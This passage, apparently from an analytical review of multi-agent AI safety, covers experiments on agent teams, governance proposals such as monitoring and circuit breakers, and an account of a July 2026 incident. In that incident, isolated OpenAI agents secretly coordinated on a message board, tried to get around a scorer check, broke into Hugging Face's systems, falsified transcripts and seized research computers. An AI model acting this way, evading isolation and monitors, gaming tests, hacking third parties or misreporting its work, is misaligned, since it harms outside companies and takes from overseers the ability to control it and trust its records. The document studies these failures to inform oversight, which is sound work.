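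This explanation is plausible, but the analysis probably makes it look stronger than it is. The AI model that recorded these behaviours from the transcripts also had access to how each run ended. It had to support every finding with a quotation, but the information that patients would have died may still have affected what it looked for. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently helped to explain the gap only for Opus 4.7.

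Among the remedies tested, having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In the best remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one programmer was responsible for meeting them and could change anyone's code. This brought the sepsis teams back to about the single agent's level with every model, though in the news task the Opus 4.6 team remained 8 points behind. The written requirements seem to have worked by making agents' decisions more cautious, and they did not lead agents to test more.

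Both studies used tasks that force a choice between safety and profit, so they don't show how often ordinary teams cause harm. They also share several researchers, and the clear gaps are all in Claude models. Some independent evidence comes from moral dilemmas. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) tested six models alone and in discussions between two or three agents. After a discussion, all six found it more acceptable to harm one person directly to benefit others. Human groups shift in the same direction, and philosophers disagree about whether the shift is a mistake. Still, a developer who has approved a model's moral judgement can't assume that a group of copies will judge the same way.

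### When restraint is a disadvantage

In these experiments, one organisation controls the whole team and can appoint someone to look after safety. No single organisation controls agents that belong to competitors. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) compare such agents to a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while the other ten keep fishing and come home with a full catch. If nobody punishes the ten, fewer boats will turn back next time. Bariach and Law worry about "unruly swarms", populations of agents whose collective behaviour is unpredictable even if each agent is safe. They argue that some agents will always have different values or none, and that agents don't yet have the norms, reputations and laws that keep people in check.

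Even a modest disadvantage for careful agents can add up. If agents that ignore safety rules start with a tenth of the market, and the ratio of their business to that of careful agents rises by 10% a month, they will have more than half the market after two years.

Courts can fine an agent's owner, and some customers will pay more for an agent that doesn't break the law on their behalf, but the comparison assumes that restraint is a disadvantage and that nobody rewards it. Bariach and Law support their claim with an analogy rather than data. In the test over several generations, the Claude groups stayed cooperative under selection, but each group ran on a single model, so its agents never competed with less cooperative rivals. Mixing the models within a group would test the argument better.

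Bariach and Law also accept that safer agents make a safer population more likely, which is an important concession. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has an independent 0.1% chance of causing an accident. The chance of at least one accident is then 63%, but it falls to less than 10% if developers make each agent ten times as safe. Safer agents help even more when a harmful plan needs several of them to cooperate. If five agents have to agree and each does so half the time, the plan succeeds about 3% of the time. If each agrees only 10% of the time, it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. Copies of one model tend to agree with each other, so the real benefit would be smaller, but it could still be large.

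Shen and colleagues' results support this reply. When they varied the mix of agents, the group's ethics scores rose with the share of agents that had not been told to ignore ethics. Srinivasan and colleagues' remedy also relies on an agent using its authority well. Safer agents help less when the harm comes from behaviour that is acceptable in each agent individually, as with the pricing programs, because there may be no bad agent to improve.

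People also disagree about whether a group dynamic led OpenAI's agents to break into another company's systems in July 2026. The forum comment *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us* argues that no group dynamic was needed, because each agent cared more about its goal than about the law. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that messages on a shared board may have led the agents to see themselves as parts of a swarm. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, suspects that rogue agents may be forming tribes. One test would be to put one of the agents in the same situation without the others and see whether it did the same.

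### Limits on size and tests before release

Davenport (2026) makes the simplest proposal in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, arguing that people can supervise perhaps fewer than ten agents and that governments should outlaw large swarms. Such a law would be hard to apply, because a model can start copies of itself, and a thousand companies with nine agents each could still form a network of 9,000. Small teams aren't necessarily safe either, since the team that did badly on the sepsis task had nine members.

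Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents together before release. A company can do this with its own agents, and the sepsis experiments show that it can reveal problems that tests of a single agent miss. When the agents come from different companies, the developers have to cooperate on the tests, and they may not want to show competitors an unreleased model. Hammond and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes could help arrange these joint tests. But no test can include every agent a new one will eventually interact with.

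### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues have the most detailed plan, which they designed with patchwork AGI in mind. It has four layers, so that one can catch what another misses:

- Market design: agents trade inside a controlled environment, with limited access to the outside world and rules that make harmful behaviour expensive.
- Agent safety: each agent has to meet minimum standards before it can enter. For example, an authorised person must be able to stop it, along with any work it has passed to others.
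- Monitoring: people and programs watch the whole market for signs of trouble.
- Regulation: laws, insurance and international agreements hold owners responsible.

If each of the four layers independently stopped 80% of failures, only 0.16% would get past them all, but as many as 20% could get through if the layers tended to miss the same failures. Tomašev and colleagues rely on the layers failing for different reasons, which may be hard to achieve. For instance, all four need accurate records of what agents did, so a group that could falsify the records might defeat several layers at once.

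One market rule would charge agents a fee for filling a shared database with repetitive text, which makes the database slower and less useful for everyone else. The fee would rise with the amount of repetition. "Circuit breakers" would slow down particular agents or pause most activity when something unusual happened. Safety certificates would let careful agents charge more, which would directly address the problem of the fishing boats if buyers value the certificates.

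The operator of the market would enforce most of these rules, while auditors, insurers and governments would supervise it from outside. Financial exchanges already stop trading when prices move too sharply, which offers some support for the idea. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that most of the other measures are undeveloped. The plan could cover agents with different owners, but only while those agents stay inside the market. An owner who finds the rules too expensive can deal with others elsewhere unless the law forbids it. Closing the market off further would make it safer but less useful, because most of its value comes from what agents do in the outside world. If the operator has enough power to control everyone, a company or a group of agents that took over its systems would have that power too.

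Monitoring includes searching for stable clusters of agents, or "intelligence cores". Tomašev and colleagues would keep some warning signs secret, since agents that knew the thresholds could stay just below them. A company could map its own agents fairly easily, but mapping agents across several companies would again require records that those companies may not want to share. Nobody has shown that such a map can distinguish a dangerous cluster from a productive research team, whose stable members would also exchange a lot of information. Finding a cluster might therefore be a good reason to investigate further, but not to shut anything down.

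### Courts and auditors for agents

Evans and colleagues call their plan for court-like institutions "institutional alignment". They think an agent's ability to fill its role matters more than which agent it is. Governments would run AI systems that check the ones used by companies and other parts of government. For example, a labour department's system might examine a company's hiring program for discrimination. People would still hold some roles.

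Evans and colleagues offer no experiment, but the sepsis task provides a small one. Giving an agent a defined role with authority over the whole system helped a great deal, while adding reviewers who could only ask for changes made little difference. This suggests that roles matter, but that they need real authority. Who fills a role probably matters more than Evans and colleagues suggest, however. If the judge, both lawyers and the jury are copies of one model, they may all overlook the same flaw in the evidence, and using different models would only partly fix this.

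Institutions of this kind could work across owners if all the owners accepted their authority. Baronchelli thinks it more likely that a few large platforms will govern their own agents strictly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. Baronchelli would prefer to divide the powers among several institutions. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a technical version of this division, in which separate bodies set the rules, do the work and judge the results, with a blockchain as the shared record. The system exists mainly as a design, and Ruan's foundation has a commercial interest in it.

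People also need to know when they have a reason to complain. Baronchelli describes a marketplace at Anthropic in which Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when a stronger model represented the seller and for $38 when a weaker one did. Employees with the weaker model got worse deals but rated them about as fair as the other employees rated theirs.

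Even someone who can prove harm may find nobody to hold responsible. Hammond and colleagues explain that legal liability often depends on whether a person failed to take reasonable care, and all the agents' owners may have taken reasonable care. Tomašev and colleagues point to company law, which can hold a firm liable as a single legal person without identifying the guilty employee. That would suit a group of agents with one owner. But a loose network of agents from fifty companies may not have a registered address or money to pay damages, as a firm does. If the companies' pricing programs raise prices together without any agreement, a customer who pays too much has no obvious defendant to sue.

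## The 1,200 OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person told them to communicate or to break in. The incident is the closest real case so far to the kind of group the claim describes, but it wasn't an experiment, so there is no control group.

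*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest independent account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both of which study risks from AI. They explain that OpenAI was testing the computer security skills of tens of thousands of agents, each with one task. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the permitted way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. So most of the agents in the group were stuck.

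### How the agents ran the group

The agents began organising themselves on the evening of 8 July, when one with an impossible task left a request for help where others could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this improvised message board. By 13 July, the total exceeded 70,000 messages and files.

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived that had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and it became the main coordinator. It assigned work to particular agents hundreds of times, and those agents often passed parts of it on to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator. But it was never in sole charge. By a rough estimate, its share of all assignments fell from 20% on 9 July to 5% on 11 July,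 when other agents were organising the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents also developed rules for sharing files and equipment. "HOLD" asked others to wait, "VETO" blocked a plan, and some shared files had an "owner", the only agent supposed to change them. In one team, a file disappeared and its owner didn't answer. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. Other agents were less careful. One gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and took their silence as consent. OpenAI quotes another agent complaining that a peer was blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause.

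New customs spread when agents copied each other. On 9 July, one agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, another agent set one up, apparently independently, and this time other agents slowly adopted the idea. One agent that copied it ended up with 124 entries in its mailbox. On 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. Nineteen of them sent 429 signed messages that day, though at least one recipient seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

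Some agents took risks for the group by volunteering for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing the test, and whose results only the other agents would learn. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard. One volunteer wrote in its reasoning that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but it decided to go ahead because the information would be valuable to many others. Many volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves, so they had less to lose than it seems. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments backed out when its own turn came, because it put the risk to its task at more than 10% and saw little to gain.

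### Whether it outperformed its best member

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. OpenAI agrees that pooling their work took the agents well beyond what one could do. Nobody ran a controlled comparison by giving a single agent the same problem and the group's total budget, so these are judgements. Wijk and colleagues also say it is hard to know how difficult the milestones were, and how much of the coordination helped the agents rather than distracting them.

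The judgement is plausible, though, because sharing discoveries can greatly improve the chance of finishing a job that has several difficult steps. Suppose a break-in takes two steps, and an agent has a 0.2% chance of managing each. A single agent gets through both about four times in a million. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that at least one gets through both is about 0.5%. But if the first agent to manage step one tells all the others how, and they all try step two, the chance rises to about 83%. These figures are invented, and copies of one model are less independent than the calculation assumes, but the real attack developed in a similar way. When one agent found a way to read Hugging Face's internal data on 11 July, hundreds of others dropped their own projects to build on it.

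A single agent that could make 1,200 attempts at each step would also have an 83% chance, so the group in this example passes the best-member test but not the equal-compute test. Some of the real experiments seemed to need several agents, since an agent whose run has ended can't read the result. But one agent that kept notes between runs could probably have done them too.

Most of this work did nothing to raise the agents' scores on the test, which was their goal. Within an hour of the board's first message, one agent had proposed a way to cheat that would have earned a perfect score, and another soon confirmed that it gave the right answer. But the agents had read the research paper that describes the test, and they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers. Hundreds of them spent days trying to get around this check, and most of those that attacked Hugging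 Face did so to learn more about it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent that submitted the cheat on the first evening would have done as well as the whole group.

### How far it was from superintelligence

The group's achievements were nearly all in computer security, and nobody has compared them with what a team of human experts could do in the same time. The group showed no sign of superhuman ability across general tasks. Its mistaken belief about the scorer is a good example of correlated errors. More than a thousand agents could discuss the belief freely, but they had similar training and relied on the same paper, so adding more agents did little to correct it.

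They were better at correcting smaller mistakes. The agents' computers sometimes restarted without warning, and the agents tried to find out why. An early theory was that the computers were short of memory, but the agents dropped it as more of them reported restarts that didn't fit. One agent predicted the next wave of restarts from very little evidence, and others quickly showed that the prediction was wrong. The largest waves still surprised the agents, who then built automatic logs to study the problem.

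A group of agents can be dangerous long before it is superintelligent. *The rise and fall of agent civilizations* (Patel, 2026) quotes Cotra's view that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, compared with the cheating known six months earlier. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview with Patel, Cotra explains that earlier agents typically cheated by taking shortcuts that needed minutes, whereas these agents pursued plans over several days, gathered abilities that might be useful later, and made sacrifices for each other.

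The percentage is only an impression, since nobody can measure the distance to a takeover. Cotra's reasons are stronger, but they are more about what the agents were willing to do than how intelligent they were together. Cotra also mentions an important mitigating fact, that the agents hardly thought about people at all. They rarely tried to deceive humans, but they didn't warn them either. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of those agents did.

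### Whether anyone designed it

Nobody at OpenAI chose the group's members, gave it a common goal or wrote its rules, so the group is strong evidence that a large, organised group of agents can form without a plan. People disagree about what kind of group it was and how much of the organisation was new.

Patel describes three "civilizations". In this account, the first arose in May during training and ended in early July, when OpenAI unknowingly wiped its message board. The second attacked Hugging Face. The third, which ran on a newer model, found the second's messages after 13 July and took control of some of OpenAI's own research computers. Patel responds to critics of such human language that anyone who found an alien species behaving this way would call it a civilization.

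Morris, who studies the psychology of human groups, prefers the word "tribe". Ants and birds in a swarm only react to their neighbours, but members of a tribe also imitate their peers, which creates norms. They share ideals that can require sacrifice, and they maintain institutions that outlast any one member. The mailboxes, the volunteers and the signed messages fit this description well. Morris goes too far in writing that the agents were becoming conscious of themselves as a community, because the logs are evidence only that they wrote about being one.

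Much of this can be explained by how similar the agents were. About 95% of them ran on a single research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of one model can agree on so many rules within days much more easily than 1,200 human strangers could, because they tend to produce and accept the same ideas. Two agents, for example, invented the mailbox separately. In the interview with Cotra, Patel accepts this point, saying of such closely related minds that "it's like one guy, really".

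OpenAI had also trained its models to work with other agents on some tasks, and it believes the unauthorised communication grew out of that training. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the research model was in training when agents were already using an improvised message board. The model may therefore have learned some of the behaviour that looks like a civilization rising again.

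Other writers think the discussion has become too excited. *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* attributes the explosive reaction to commentators who already had stories of escaping superintelligence in mind. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* calls the incident more a systems problem than an alignment problem, meaning that the surrounding software and safeguards matter more than the model's goals. It favours describing the incident in the dry style of an air accident report. OpenAI has some evidence for the systems view. In a later test, its agents' tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses for ordinary customers.

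Even if the agents were copies with a habit of cooperating, nobody had told them to divide hundreds of jobs among themselves or appoint owners for shared files. But the case may not generalise far, because the conditions were unusually favourable. OpenAI ran large numbers of agents in parallel, gave them similar problems and had trained them to cooperate. The group was also quite unlike a patchwork AGI, because its members had one owner and similar skills. They mostly helped each other without asking for anything in return, and Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit trades.

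The agents sometimes disagreed, and OpenAI writes that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Some agents that found the board refused to join the attack because they considered it unethical. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed this as manipulative, and the first agent complied. But deferring to peers could also weaken an agent's scruples. One agent that doubted whether it should run code on Hugging Face's systems went ahead after a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

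### Six days to find out what happened

The inquiry shows how much there is to read when debugging a group of this size. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most were fragments of files, leaving some 63,000 separate messages. At ten seconds each, these alone would take one person 175 hours to read, about as long as three people work in six ten-hour days. There were also about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

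Wijk and colleagues therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI gave them, or roughly $300 per transcript. Guo and colleagues' tests of failure attribution cost well under a cent per run, but those runs were far shorter and didn't have to be pieced together into one account.

To find out how much evidence they were missing, the investigators took random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. The roughly 285 transcripts they had on their second visit covered only about 30% of the activity. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, and on the third visit the investigators could identify the likely author of 99 messages out of 100. According to Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra and the others had known until then that agents posted holds and vetoes, but not whether these had any effect or were play-acting.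 They had also thought that "PHASEONE", the beginning of the coordinator's name, referred to a stage of some project.

Even in the larger set, most transcripts lacked a small part of what the agent had done, and none gave the times of individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. Agents had also falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were all obvious, small experiments, but they can't rule out subtler falsification.

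The AI analysts made mistakes as well. One left a large amount of data out of a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, which may have made those agents seem more honest or better coordinated than they were. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch the analysts lying, but aren't confident they would have noticed.

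The most serious gap is that nobody could rerun the group with one thing changed, because OpenAI had barred even its own researchers from using the main research model after the incident. Patel suspects that tasks about hacking made the agents more inclined to break rules. Cotra thinks the impossibility of the tasks mattered more, since an OpenAI agent given an impossible biology task also broke out of its test environment. Reruns with different tasks could help settle this. The investigators also couldn't explain why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, all stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July.

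The report by Wijk and colleagues doesn't cover the later intrusion into OpenAI's own computers, and OpenAI could remove anything from it that wasn't already public. They say the redactions didn't affect their main conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also admit that while editing, they worried that companies might stop inviting outsiders to investigate.

This makes a good case that large groups are hard to understand, but it doesn't compare them with an equally capable single model. The investigators got as far as they did because the agents wrote down their reasoning and sent each other messages in something close to English.

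### Why the first repair failed

OpenAI had evidence of the problem well before July. According to its technical report, an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert linked it to a test in which agents were using such a board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' traffic crashed the software service they were using to communicate. Engineers took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found, which also erased the board. The leaders responsible for handling such incidents didn't realise that the board existed or what it meant.

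OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new board. The engineers had repaired the software, but the model still tended to look for other agents when it was stuck. A single agent can also keep a bad habit after someone removes one way of acting on it, but the group got around the repair faster because only one agent had to find a new way to communicate. OpenAI didn't notice the intrusion until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported the attack.

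OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which are AI systems that read agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring in hindsight. Cotra also worries that future monitors could side with the agents they are supposed to watch. Still, the estimate suggests that the main failure in July was that nobody was reading the agents' reasoning, not that it was too hard to understand.

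In August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It had paused part of the training of models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run remained on hold. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in this kind of training or testing. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to stop the agents. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. It has not given up on large groups of agents, and thirteen days after publishing these measures it announced the Navier–Stokes proof, the work of 10,000 agents that it had deliberately let message each other.
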